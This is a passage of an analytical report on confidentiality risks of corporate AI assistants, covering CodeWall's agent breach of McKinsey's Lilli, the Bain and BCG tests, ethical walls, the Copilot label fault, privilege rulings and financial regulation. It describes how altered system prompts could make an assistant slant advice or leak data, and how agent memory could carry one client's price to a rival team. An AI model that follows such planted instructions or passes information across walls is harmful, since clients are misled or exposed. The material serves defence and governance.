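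Accounts differ on whether CodeWall's agent had access to the 728,000 files or only to their names. CodeWall wrote that "the filenames alone were sensitive" and mentioned a download link for each file, but it did not say that the agent had opened any. A file name that pairs two companies with the word "merger", for example, can reveal a secret even if nobody opens the file. According to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, CodeWall had reached a list of file names, and a person close to McKinsey said the files themselves were stored separately and were "never at risk". Whether they were safe depends on whether the links worked without a further login, which neither side has said. *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), from Wharton's Accountable AI Lab, says the agent gained access to "728,000 confidential files", which goes beyond the evidence.

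CodeWall's agent did read some real data. The post describes live records with employee identifiers, and says the agent used a second flaw to read individual employees' search histories, "revealing what people were actively working on". A consultant's searches might well name a client. McKinsey may have found no such searches among those the agent read, or it may not count them as client data; its short statement doesn't make clear which.

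The figure of 46.5 million is probably the number of messages the database held, not the number the agent copied. Kiledjian notes that this kind of attack usually extracts data slowly, and CodeWall says it kept access to the minimum needed to confirm each problem. CodeWall published no screenshots or samples of the data that would show whether the agent copied all the messages.

McKinsey's finding of "no evidence" also has limits. Such an investigation depends on what the system recorded and how long the firm kept the records, and McKinsey has not published the forensic report or named the outside firm that helped. Price said that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. That would have given other intruders a long time to find it, although nobody has said publicly when the faulty interface went into use. McKinsey made its statement 11 days after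 CodeWall's test, which is a short time to check years of activity.

Both statements could therefore be true as worded. The flaw was serious, and CodeWall could have read a great deal, but there is no sign that it read much client material. Whether anyone else got in earlier is less certain than McKinsey's statement suggests.

CodeWall stands to gain from a frightening story, since its post ends by inviting companies to try its product, as GPTZero's investigations do. Price told the *Financial Times* that he was CodeWall's only employee. The claims that best promote the product deserve the most caution. One is that the agent worked with no human involved, although Price had set the criteria for choosing a target. McKinsey has confirmed the flaw itself. *Incident 1412* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, adds no independent support because the only report it lists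 is CodeWall's post.

Several security specialists objected to calling this an AI hack. Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian company Dream11, said these were classic application security failures that happened to reach an AI system. He is right about the cause, since any web service can fail to require a login, but the consequences are different for an assistant because of what its database holds.

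### Why chat logs are worth more than the files

A firm's document library is spread over many folders, with access lists that reflect its engagements, but a chat log can bring material from all of them together. Consultants paste in passages from client documents, explain the background and ask about their concerns. A consultant preparing a slide that says only that a client should consider selling a division may have given the assistant the lowest price the client would accept and the reasons for its hurry.

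The log is also easy to search. Consultants have often already picked out the important figures and explained why they matter, whereas an intruder in a file store would have to work out which of thousands of spreadsheets are important. One search for a company's name could bring up conversations from its own advisers and from teams advising its competitors, even if ethical walls separate those teams. The assistant can also pass information between engagements without any intruder, by retrieving it for the wrong person.

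CodeWall's later test of Bain, another large consultancy, shows how much users' questions alone can reveal. In April 2026, CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform* described reaching 9,989 conversations with the chatbot in Pyxis, a market data tool. In some, employees of consumer food brands that were Bain clients asked about each other's companies. One employee asked how many customers one company had lost to another. Part of Bain's private equity practice uses Pyxis to assess companies, according to OODA Loop's *Bain & Co vulnerability exposed by hacker a month after McKinsey*.

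Bain disputed CodeWall's account of the scope, saying that Pyxis was separate from its core client systems and held no proprietary data, according to Rankiteo's *Bain & Company and Boston Consulting Group*. The market data may not have been proprietary, and CodeWall itself described it as sanitised. But a client's question about a rival reveals what the client is planning or afraid of, even if the answer comes from data that anyone can buy.

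Other industries have the same problem. The Wharton article compares the Lilli case with one at Sears Home Services, an American repair company, where a researcher found 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings in databases without passwords. In both cases, the company had kept a vast number of conversations that its staff or customers probably thought of as passing.

### How altered system prompts could change advice

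An intruder could also have changed the assistant's instructions. Lilli's system prompts, which set out how it should answer, cite sources and refuse requests, were in the database that CodeWall's agent could write to. CodeWall does not say that it changed any of them. An attacker who changed a prompt would have affected every consultant whose requests used it, without having to change the program's code.

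Suppose a consultant asks Lilli to compare two companies that a client might buy, and an intruder has added a line telling the assistant to favour one of them and leave out its debts. The answer could still cite real McKinsey documents, and each citation could support the sentence it follows. Checking the citations would therefore not reveal the omission. The consultant would notice it only by knowing the subject well or by redoing the research without the tool.

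CodeWall lists other possibilities, including instructions to slip confidential information into answers that staff then copy into client documents. It says that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail", but Kiledjian points out that this depends on whether the database records changes and whether the firm keeps earlier versions of its prompts. CodeWall also says that an altered prompt could make the assistant ignore access controls, but that is possible only if the firm enforces them through the prompt instead of a permission check during retrieval.

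A model may also follow a planted instruction inconsistently, and a crude instruction would probably produce answers strange enough for staff to complain. The realistic danger is a small change that affects a few topics.

Tampering with data could have a similar effect. In March 2026 CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* reported that outsiders could alter a store of workforce and market data at Boston Consulting Group through an interface that, again, required no login. CodeWall warned that an attacker could have corrupted the figures behind the firm's client advice. BCG said the store was isolated and held anonymised and public data. That addresses confidentiality but not tampering, because a wrong salary benchmark can lead to a bad recommendation even if the correct one was public.

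McKinsey's statement says the firm found no evidence of unauthorised access to client information, but it does not mention the prompts, which leaves open whether anyone had changed them before CodeWall arrived. The Wharton article recommends that, after any such incident, firms ask whether someone altered the model's behaviour and whether they need to recheck past outputs. For Lilli, the first step would be to compare the prompts in use on 28 February with the versions McKinsey's developers had approved. McKinsey has not said whether it did this.

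### Which controls would have helped

Four controls bear directly on the Lilli case. Only the first would have kept CodeWall out.

| Control | What it would have done at McKinsey | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A login on every interface | Stopped an outsider without a password from reaching the flaw | Stolen passwords and dishonest staff |
| Separate stores for chats, documents and prompts | Confined the intruder to one kind of data | Whatever that one store holds |
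| Short retention of chats | Left far fewer messages to read | Recent conversations, often the most sensitive |
| Monitored prompt changes | Revealed tampering and allowed the firm to reverse it | Theft of data |

A login is the easiest of these measures to implement and would have helped the most. McKinsey already required one on most of its interfaces but failed to apply the rule to all of them. A firm can find such gaps by listing every interface and trying each one without credentials, which doesn't require sophisticated AI. But a login only protects an interface if the password stays secret. At Bain, CodeWall's agent got in with a working username and password that it found in a file on the public website.

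Storing documents, chats and prompts separately limits what an intruder can reach when the login fails. Each store should have its own credentials, and the part of the system that handles searches should not have permission to change prompts. If the person close to McKinsey was right that the files were stored separately and never at risk, separation protected the files but was missing for the chats and prompts. Encrypting the chats would also help, provided the database did not automatically decrypt them for anyone who got in through the application.

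If use had been steady since July 2023, deleting chats after three months would have left about 4.4 million messages instead of 46.5 million. Use has grown, so the true number would be higher, but the reduction would still be large. But a firm may need old chats to investigate a complaint or defend a claim, and it cannot lawfully delete material that it has a duty to preserve for litigation. It could keep older chats out of reach of an intruder like CodeWall's agent by moving them to an archive that the live assistant cannot access.

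The Wharton article recommends protecting prompts with access controls, saved versions, integrity checks and a record of every change, so that a firm can detect and undo an unauthorised edit. The approved copies and the record of changes should be kept outside the database that holds the working prompts. Otherwise an intruder who can rewrite a prompt may also be able to alter its approved copy and the record. Before using a prompt, the software can compare it with the approved copy and refuse to run if they differ. This takes little effort, because a firm has few prompts compared with its chats and documents.

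The article also suggests testing with autonomous agents, which CodeWall sells. The Lilli case offers some support, since Price says ordinary scanners and human testers had missed the flaw. But one success does not show that such agents are better in general, and CodeWall has not published how often its agent finds nothing or raises false alarms.

The publicly known repairs cover the open interfaces and the development environment. McKinsey has not said whether it moved the prompts, shortened the time it keeps chats or began to monitor changes. The answer also matters to clients, because McKinsey offers them a version of Lilli's underlying architecture. It has not said whether any client's version had the same flaw.

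## How client information can cross from one engagement to another

A login can stop outsiders like CodeWall, but even when staff use an in-house assistant as the firm intends, it can give one client's information to a team working for another.

Suppose a firm advises two companies, Alder and Birch, that both want to buy the same packaging maker. Accountants and consultants often assess one target for several bidders; whether a law firm may do so depends on local conflict-of-interest rules. Both clients have agreed to the arrangement, and an ethical wall separates their teams. Alder has told its team that it will pay up to $410 million. If Birch's team learns that figure, Birch can offer $411 million and win.

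### Four routes for one number

Retrieval is the most direct way for client information to cross between engagements. An analyst on Birch's team asks the assistant what the packaging maker is worth. Alder's valuation covers the same company, so it is one of the closest matches in the firm's files, and only the permission check prevents the assistant from retrieving it.

The check can fail because someone saved the valuation in a folder open to the whole department or filed it under the wrong engagement. Pereyra (2026), in *Agents and Ethical Walls*, adds that a takeover target may share its name with an existing client. Intapp's *The three hidden gaps in your ethical walls* describes firms that enforce a wall in their engagement management system but not in their document store. Intapp calls this the most common failure, though it gives no figures. Loose permissions did less harm when staff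 had to browse folders, because few people would open the wrong one by chance, but an assistant searches all of them in seconds. Its answer may draw on Alder's valuation without quoting it, saying only that a determined buyer would probably stop near $410 million.

An assistant's memory can carry confidential information between engagements even if every document permission is correct. Some assistants keep notes from one task to the next so that staff don't have to explain the background again. An AI agent might spend a week on Alder's bid and save a note of the $410 million ceiling. If the firm then puts the same agent, or another that shares its memory, on Birch's bid, the software may add the note to the new prompt. A permission check on documents will not stop this, because the information is no longer in a document with an access list. A lawyer moved from Alder's team to Birch's would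 know to refuse, but an agent has no such instinct, as Pereyra points out.

Training on client material spreads information more slowly, but it is harder to undo. If the firm trains a model on its engagement files, Alder's price may affect the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes. Every user gets the same parameters, so a permission check can't filter them. The model is unlikely to reproduce a figure from a single memo accurately, just as models get rarely mentioned birthdays wrong, but it is more likely to reproduce a sentence that recurs in 30 drafts of a bid letter. Because training takes time, Birch would more likely benefit in a later auction, by using a model that had learned how Alder values companies. Deleting Alder's files after training would not change the model.

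This danger is the reason for the ABA's rule that lawyers need informed consent before they put client information into a tool that learns from it. Removing names from the files only partly solves the problem. *Digital strangers in litigation* (Goraya, Makhani and Nigam, 2025) warns that large models can detect patterns that identify people in anonymised data. A client company could likewise be identified from a few details, for example that it makes packaging, has three plants and went on sale in March.

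Client information can cross when staff reuse prompts and past work, even if the software works correctly. An associate on Alder's team saves a useful prompt to the firm's shared library. It asks for a valuation of a packaging company "for a buyer that can pay $410 million and plans to close two plants". A colleague on Birch's team opens it as a template and sees those details. Firms have long reused slides and memos, and careful staff remove the client's details first. They may not think to do so with a prompt, because it looks more like a tool than a client document.

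Firms can also lose track of what they reuse. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, a British immigration case decided by the Upper Tribunal in November 2025, a solicitor suggested that false citations in a court document might have come from an "old precedent from previous cases". He said he had found and deleted it, but he could not say clearly what kind of document it was or how many other cases it had affected. The judges had doubts about his evidence, and the case concerned false citations rather than a client's secrets, but a firm that cannot identify its own template would also not know which client's details it contained.

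### Why nobody may notice

It is not known how often information has crossed between engagements in these ways. Pereyra and Intapp both say the danger is real, but neither names a firm, a client or a date. Better-documented cases involve exposure outside the firm. CodeWall reached Lilli from outside, and a British solicitor admitted putting client documents into ChatGPT, according to Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT*. The lack of named cases is only weak evidence that firms are safe, because this kind of leak is hard to detect.

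This leak is much harder to catch than an invented court case. Birch's analyst sees a sensible estimate and doesn't know what Alder's files contain. Alder's team would recognise the figure at once, but the wall prevents them from seeing Birch's work. Alder itself learns only that it lost by a million dollars, which also happens in honest auctions.

The software may leave no record of a leak. When a lawyer tries to open a file behind an ethical wall, the system blocks and records the attempt. Intapp explains that an AI tool often has broad search rights and applies the wall through its own settings, without recording each time it does so. If an update or a missing parameter disables the wall, the records look the same. The firm may find out only when a client notices something odd, or when an opponent asks a court to disqualify the firm and the breach emerges in discovery. A firm that finds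 a leak itself has good reason to resolve it privately with the two clients.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot fault

In early 2026 a confidentiality control failed in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and Microsoft's other office programs. The fault shows how such a control can fail while staff keep working, though no one has reported that information moved between clients as a result.

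Copilot's customers can put a sensitivity label on an email or document and set a rule that Copilot must not process anything with that label. Copilot Chat nevertheless summarised labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, which customers reported on 21 January. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" in advisory CW1226324 on 3 February. By 10 February it was rolling out a fix, which it expected to finish by 24 February, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).

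Office365ITPros, a site for administrators, tested the rule after the fix had arrived. Its author sent a message labelled Confidential about an imaginary "Project Bunny" and then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot answered that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The rule was working, and the author already knew about the message. Between two walled teams, however, the same answer would reveal too much, because Birch's analyst should not learn that the firm holds a confidential email about a rival bid.

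Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization* quotes Microsoft's reply. The company said that the fault gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorized to see" and that its access controls had remained intact, but conceded that the behaviour "did not meet our intended Copilot experience". The claim about access is plausible, since users had written the emails themselves and kept them in their own mailboxes.

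A label restricts what software may do with a text, even when the person using the software is allowed to read it. A client may have agreed that its lawyers can read an email without agreeing that an AI system can process it. A firm that relied on labels to keep such emails out of AI systems broke that agreement without knowing. Microsoft found the fault in only two folders, but a sent reply often quotes the message it answers. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* presumed that Copilot could therefore also read incoming emails, which would include the client's own words.

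Some people also legitimately work on both sides of a wall. A partner who handles conflicts of interest may have written to both Alder's team and Birch's. The label could have kept those emails out of a summary about the packaging maker, but access permissions would not, because they are all in the partner's own mailbox.

Microsoft declined to disclose how many organisations the Copilot fault had affected, according to LawFuel's *Microsoft’s Copilot AI Read Your Confidential Emails*. Office365ITPros asked for a report on whether the error had always existed or had come with a later change, and said that Sent Items is an easy folder to test. Microsoft listed the Office365ITPros author's organisation as affected, but the author noticed nothing until a reader pointed out the problem in a comment.

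Even labels that work as designed don't block Copilot everywhere. In *Outlook Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential E-mails*, Tsai quotes Microsoft's documentation as saying that content excluded from Copilot in certain Office programs "remains available" to it in other scenarios. Office365ITPros recommends also using a setting that hides whole SharePoint sites (Microsoft's shared document stores) from Copilot. The setting doesn't depend on staff labelling each file correctly, but it doesn't protect mailboxes.

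### How software can enforce an ethical wall

Firms designed their walls for people, so they restrict folders and email groups, notify the staff concerned, and sometimes put teams on separate floors. Pereyra, who writes for the legal AI company Harvey, argues that agents strain these walls because they choose what to read. A lawyer who asks an agent to review a buyer's promises in a contract may not know that it has opened 50 documents to do so. Agents also keep what they find for later tasks, and they work too fast for anyone to supervise each step. A junior lawyer may review 30 to 50 documents a day, while an agent can process hundreds in minutes.

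Harvey and Intapp, which have announced a partnership, both sell software that enforces walls on agents. Their commercial interest is a reason to doubt any claim they make about how common the problem is, but their account of the mechanism is sound. If anything, Pereyra distinguishes too sharply between agents and chatbots. An ordinary chat assistant that searches the firm's files also selects the passages it reads, so firms that have not adopted agents need the same controls.

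The most important control is the permission check, which the software should repeat at every retrieval for both the person asking and the engagement at hand. A senior partner may have the right to open files from dozens of engagements, and an assistant with all the partner's rights could mix them. Pereyra therefore wants each agent confined to a single engagement. The software should take its list of walls from the firm's existing conflict and document systems, because a second list would soon differ from the first. Timing also matters because, as Intapp describes, an agent may start work on a new engagement after the conflict check but before every system has the wall in place.

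Confining an assistant to one engagement limits its ability to search the firm's past work, which is partly why firms bought these tools. The vendors do not discuss this drawback. A firm could keep some of this ability by adding a separate library of old documents cleared for general use, but clearing them properly takes skilled staff, and re-identification remains a problem.

If the software cannot determine whether the user may see a document, it should refuse access. Pereyra says that document systems often grant access instead and record it for later review. This can be reasonable when the reader is a person, who may realise they have opened the wrong file and close it. An agent uses whatever it receives, so it should skip the document and tell the user that something is missing. The notice should not give the title, since a title such as "Alder final offer" reveals a good deal by itself.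 Pereyra counts it as a breach if an agent reads a walled document, even when no lawyer sees the result. That is strict, but a firm would struggle to prove that the text had no influence on the agent's draft.

Memory needs the same boundary. Each engagement should have its own store of notes, which the software opens only for tasks on that engagement. Agents that share a memory should count as one agent for this purpose. Otherwise the firm could assign separate agents to Alder and Birch and still let them read the same notes.

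The software should also log every document it reads, along with the user, the engagement and the walls in force at the time. Firms may need this log in court. In *Bolkiah v KPMG* (1999), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, stopped KPMG from working against the interests of a former client because the firm could not show that its ethical wall would hold. Goraya and colleagues cite the case for the "heavy burden" of proving no real risk of disclosure. A complete log showing that Birch's assistant never opened Alder's files would be good evidence. Someone outside both teams has to review the log. It should record document numbers instead of contents, so that it does not become another store of confidential information like Lilli's chats.

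These controls do not cover training or saved prompts. The simplest way to protect against leaks through training is to keep client files out of the training data for shared models. Before adding a prompt to the common library, someone should remove any client details from it.

Intapp advises firms to test their walls by giving a trial agent an engagement it should not be able to see. A firm could extend the test by putting a dummy document with an invented price behind the wall, then having a user on the other side ask the assistant about the target company. If the assistant returns the price, information is getting through the wall. The firm should repeat the test after every software update, because a pass shows only that the wall worked at the time of the test.

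### Privilege and *United States v. Heppner*

The best-known American ruling on whether privilege covers what people type into an AI system concerned a public chatbot. Federal agents arrested Bradley Heppner, a company executive, in November 2025 on charges of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. They seized about 31 documents of his conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Heppner had used Claude to work out a defence after learning he was a target of the investigation. His lawyers had not asked him to, but he later shared the results with them.

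Privilege covers confidential communications between client and lawyer made to obtain or give legal advice. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) found at least two of these elements missing. Claude is not a lawyer, and the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and to disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Whether Heppner's purpose was to obtain legal advice was a closer question. He said that he had wanted material for a discussion with his lawyers, but they had not directed him to use Claude. If they had, Judge Rakoff wrote, Claude "might arguably" have functioned like a trained professional who assists a lawyer, a comparison he took from a line of cases that began with an accountant.

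Heppner's lawyers suggested that some of what he typed had come from their advice. Judge Rakoff answered in a footnote to the ruling that even if this information was privileged, Heppner had waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. By that reasoning, a client who pastes a memo from its law firm into a public chatbot may lose privilege over its contents, even if the firm's own assistant is secure.

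In *Heppner*, Judge Rakoff also rejected a claim based on work product, a separate American doctrine that protects material prepared for litigation. He limited the doctrine to material prepared by lawyers or at their direction, but other courts have read it more broadly. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, call *Heppner* "the lone outlier". Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) describes another dispute, about an expert witness, in which the order was on hold in July.

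| Ruling in 2026 | Who used AI | Result on work product |
|---|---|---|
| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Michigan federal court, 10 February | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Protected |
| *Heppner*, New York federal court, 17 February | A defendant acting without his lawyers' direction | Not protected |
| *Morgan v. V2X*, Colorado federal court, 30 March | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Protected, but he had to name any tool that had processed confidential material |
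| *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, Connecticut federal court, 18 May | An expert witness | Prompts not protected; order on hold |
| *Tate Group v. Legacy*, Texas Business Court, 3 June | A principal of a company that had lawyers | Chats protected, but the company had to identify the documents it had shared with ChatGPT |
| *Assini v. Hayward*, New York state court, 4 June | A defendant without a lawyer | Protected; the court blocked a subpoena to OpenAI |

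The rulings that favour AI users are limited because they concern work product, not privilege. A party generally loses work product protection by disclosing material to an opponent, or by making it much more likely that an opponent will get it, but disclosure to almost any outsider can end privilege. Alder's lawyers, advising on a takeover with no lawsuit in prospect, would have to rely on privilege, so *Tate* and *Assini* would not help them much.

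*Archie Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026), a case unrelated to the firm Morgan & Morgan, gives the clearest guidance on choosing a tool. Judge Dominguez Braswell compared AI systems with email, which people use without giving up all privacy even though a company such as Google stores their messages. But she barred both sides from putting confidential material into an AI system unless the provider's contract bans training on the material, bans disclosing it except where the service requires this, and requires the provider to delete it on request. She recognised that this excludes most free and cheap tools. An in-house assistant on business terms can meet these conditions, and a firm that handles an opponent's documents under such an order must keep a written record of the contract terms.

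None of the six rulings decided whether privilege covers a law firm's use of its own assistant. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* states that, under *Heppner*, using an enterprise service would not count as disclosure to a third party. The prediction is reasonable, but Judge Rakoff did not decide the point. He wrote that the conversations lacked confidentiality "not merely because" Heppner had used a third party's platform, which suggests that using one also counted against him. A lawyer who drafts advice with the firm's assistant is in a much stronger position than Heppner, because a lawyer directs the work and the contract protects the text.

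A client's employee who asks the company's own assistant a legal question has the advantage of better privacy terms, but not of a lawyer's direction. The National Law Review argued that *Heppner* depended on consumer privacy terms and the absence of a lawyer's direction, and that changing either fact would change the analysis. But better terms alone might not be enough, because Judge Rakoff held that the fact that Claude is not a lawyer "alone disposes" of the privilege claim. Consultants and bankers should be more cautious still, because they ordinarily have no privilege to lose. Their best argument would be that a lawyer had engaged them to help with legal advice.

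In the British immigration case, Judge Fiona Lindsley took a harder line, writing that uploading confidential documents to a public chatbot such as ChatGPT puts them "on the internet in the public domain" and waives privilege. This overstates the exposure, since other people cannot simply look up what a user has uploaded. According to Osborne Clarke's *Dispute resolution*, the High Court is not bound by the remark and could take a more nuanced view. Local Government Lawyer's *Chancellor warns AI use could put legal professional privilege at risk* reported that Sir Colin Birss, a senior High Court judge, said in April 2026 that AI does not change the legal test for privilege but puts privilege at risk unless lawyers safeguard confidentiality.

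Judge Lindsley added that closed tools "such as Microsoft Copilot" can summarise documents without these risks. The decision appeared on 19 February 2026, according to the Law Gazette, while Microsoft was still finishing its repair of the Copilot fault. Her distinction is still useful for privilege, because the fault did not show the emails to outsiders. But a closed tool only keeps information inside the firm, and Alder also needs its price kept from Birch's team at the same firm.

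## Banks, brokers and auditors: supervision of internal assistants

Banks, brokers and audit firms, unlike consultancies, have regulators who can ask to see how an assistant works. The rules on supervision, customer communications and records are much older than language models, and regulators spent 2025 and 2026 working out how to apply them to assistants. Much of what bank examiners find stays private, so outsiders know far more about the rules than about how often the assistants fail.

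### How Morgan Stanley tests its assistants

Morgan Stanley, a US bank, has one of the oldest large deployments of an internal assistant. Its wealth management advisers use AI @ Morgan Stanley Assistant, a chatbot that answers questions using the bank's own research and procedures. The bank tested it with 1,000 advisers before the general release in 2023, according to The Decoder's *Morgan Stanley launches OpenAI chatbot for investment advice*.

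OpenAI, which supplies the model, describes the bank's tests in *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services*. Advisers and prompt engineers (who write the assistant's instructions) graded its summaries for accuracy and coherence, and the team revised the prompts in response. The team also tested translations for clients who speak other languages. As the document library grew to 100,000 items, the bank and OpenAI adjusted the retrieval methods. The bank also ran a daily regression test, putting a fixed set of sample questions to the assistant to check whether its answers had got worse. This is a good defence against a supplier changing the model after a firm has approved it, but it covers only the questions in the set, and someone must update the expected answers when the facts change.

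Two more tools followed in 2024, according to the Swiss business school IMD. Debrief was released in June. With the client's consent, it turns a Zoom recording of a client meeting into notes for the bank's customer database and drafts a follow-up message, which the adviser edits before sending. The bank tested Debrief on examples of different kinds of meeting to check that it caught the important action items without adding errors. AskResearchGPT, released in October, is for investment bankers, traders and research staff. A Morgan Stanley executive told CDO Magazine that every proposed use of AI needs approval from a formal governance committee.

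These tests go well beyond the training and warnings that Morgan & Morgan described to the Wyoming court. However, the account of them is a customer story from OpenAI, which sells the model. OpenAI reports that over 98 percent of adviser teams use the assistant but gives no error rate, so outsiders can see that the bank's method was sensible but not how well the assistant performed.

JPMorgan Chase's LLM Suite and the GS AI Assistant, which Goldman Sachs opened to staff firmwide in 2025, are broader tools for drafting, summarising and analysis. Smaller firms tend to begin with similar internal uses. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda* reported that brokers mostly used generative AI to summarise long documents, and that many were testing it for searching policies or client files, not for advising clients directly. These internal uses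 can still affect clients, because an adviser may look up an answer and repeat it to a client a minute later.

### What FINRA and the SEC require of brokers

FINRA is the private body that oversees US brokerage firms, under the authority of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Two of its rules matter most for an assistant. Rule 3110 requires a firm to supervise its staff under written procedures, including by reviewing their correspondence. Rule 2210 requires communications with the public to be fair, balanced and not misleading. SEC Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep their business communications for at least three years. These rules apply to whatever the firm sends out, whether a person or a machine drafted it.

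FINRA publishes an annual oversight report on what it has seen at firms and what it considers good practice. The report creates no new legal duties, but a firm that ignored it would find it harder to argue that its supervision was reasonable. The 2026 edition has a new section on generative AI. The law firm Debevoise, in *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), found this edition much more specific about monitoring than the previous year's. FINRA suggested that firms review prompts and outputs over time, keep logs of both, and record which version of the model produced each answer. If a supplier's update makes answers worse, the firm can then use the version records to find and recheck the ones written since. Another law firm, McGuireWoods (2025), noted that FINRA also wants firms to look for hallucinations and bias, and to capture AI-enabled communications in their official records.

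It is partly unsettled which conversations a broker must keep. Plyler (2025) explains in *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms use of GenAI* that chatbot output may count as correspondence, a retail communication or an institutional communication, depending on who receives it, and that each type has its own review and retention requirements. A draft that an adviser sends to a client clearly falls under these rules, but it is less clear whether a firm is legally required to keep a question that the adviser typed to the assistant and never shared. Keeping such questions is safer, although a large store of them creates the danger that CodeWall exposed at McKinsey.

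Morgan Stanley values OpenAI's promise of "zero data retention", under which OpenAI does not keep the bank's data. That protects confidentiality, but a broker still needs its own copy of anything the record-keeping rules cover. If staff paste customer details into a public chatbot, the firm loses control of the data and may have no record of the conversation. PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) rightly calls this kind of problem familiar. From 2021, US regulators fined banks and brokers more than $2 billion because staff had done business over private messaging apps and the firms had not kept the messages.

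In its 2027 report, published in December 2026, FINRA said that 25 percent of its member firms had reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. Because most member firms are small, that figure could include nearly all the large brokers and still look low. As in its 2026 report, FINRA named AI agents as an emerging risk because they may act beyond their task and build one hallucinated error on another. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) lists the safeguards FINRA suggested: narrow access to systems, no access to trading, payments or account changes, detailed activity logs, and clear authority to shut an agent down.

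Firms' written policies on AI seem to lag behind their use of it. Shaw (2026) wrote in August that few firms had clear policies on human oversight of AI (*5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*). The SEC's examiners plan to look at AI threats in the coming year, according to Almazora (2026) in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*.

### A wrong fee, from the question to the client

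Suppose a fund raised its annual charge from 0.45 to 0.75 percent in March. In June a client with $200,000 to invest asks her adviser at a brokerage what the fund costs. The adviser asks the firm's AI assistant, which retrieves last year's fact sheet because nobody has removed it from the document store, and answers 0.45 percent. The adviser recommends the fund and emails the client that it will cost her about $900 a year, when it will actually cost about $1,500.

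| Step | Main rule | Record that would help reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| The firm releases the assistant | FINRA Rule 3110, on supervision | Test results, and a dated list of the documents it can search |
| The assistant gives the adviser the old fee | FINRA Rule 3110 | A log of the question, the answer, the fact sheet and the model version |
| The adviser emails the figure to the client | FINRA Rule 2210, on communications | The email, compared with the prospectus then in force |
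| The adviser recommends the fund | The SEC's Regulation Best Interest | The adviser's notes on costs, and the fee disclosure sent to the client |
| A supervisor reviews a sample of emails | FINRA Rule 3110 | A note of which emails the supervisor read and what they checked |

The email to one client counts as correspondence, which covers written messages sent to no more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A supervisor does not have to approve it in advance. If the adviser had sent the same text to 40 clients, it would have been a retail communication, which a qualified supervisor must usually approve before it goes out. When a broker recommends a product, Regulation Best Interest also requires the broker to use reasonable care to understand what the product costs and to disclose the material fees. Relying on the assistant doesn't satisfy the adviser's duty, just as it didn't satisfy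 the duty of the lawyers in Wyoming.

A supervisor who read only the email would probably miss the error, since 0.45 percent is an ordinary fee. The log would look fine too, because the assistant reported its source correctly. Finding the error requires comparing the figure with the current prospectus. A daily regression test might also miss it if the test's expected answer was still 0.45 percent. That test would also mark the new fee as wrong.

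The log is much more useful once someone has found the error. The firm can use it to tell whether the store held an old document, the model misread a current one or the adviser mistyped the figure, each of which needs a different fix. The firm could also search the log for every answer that relied on the same fact sheet, then search the email archive for the clients who were sent the wrong fee. Finding those answers would be much harder if the log kept only questions and answers, and not the documents the assistant used.

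If the adviser had given the figure by phone, the firm might have no direct record of it, because US brokers generally do not have to record calls. In a video meeting, a tool like Debrief might write the wrong fee into its notes and repeat it in the follow-up message. This would spread the error but also leave evidence of it. The best prevention is to delete old fact sheets when fees change, or to have the assistant take fees from a database that somebody keeps current.

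### What replaced SR 11-7

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, US bank supervisors' main guidance on models for the next 15 years. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. Banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on SR 11-7, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

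The new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, which the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) calls "novel and rapidly evolving." The agencies define a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A program that gives a borrower a 3 percent chance of default fits this definition, and a bank can check it by counting how many such borrowers default. An assistant's paragraph about a fund is not a quantitative estimate, so to test the assistant, the bank has to grade many of its answers against the correct ones, as Morgan Stanley's advisers did.

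The guidance is mild even for the models it covers. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and said that failing to follow it would not lead to supervisory criticism.

Banks are still responsible for controlling their assistants despite the exclusion. *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by the software vendor Roval AI, quotes the next sentence of the guidance, where the agencies tell banks to use their own risk management to choose controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, complains that this leaves bankers to work out the hard parts themselves. The complaint is fair, although detailed rules written in April might well have been out of date by autumn. The agencies said they would ask for public comments on banks' use of AI.

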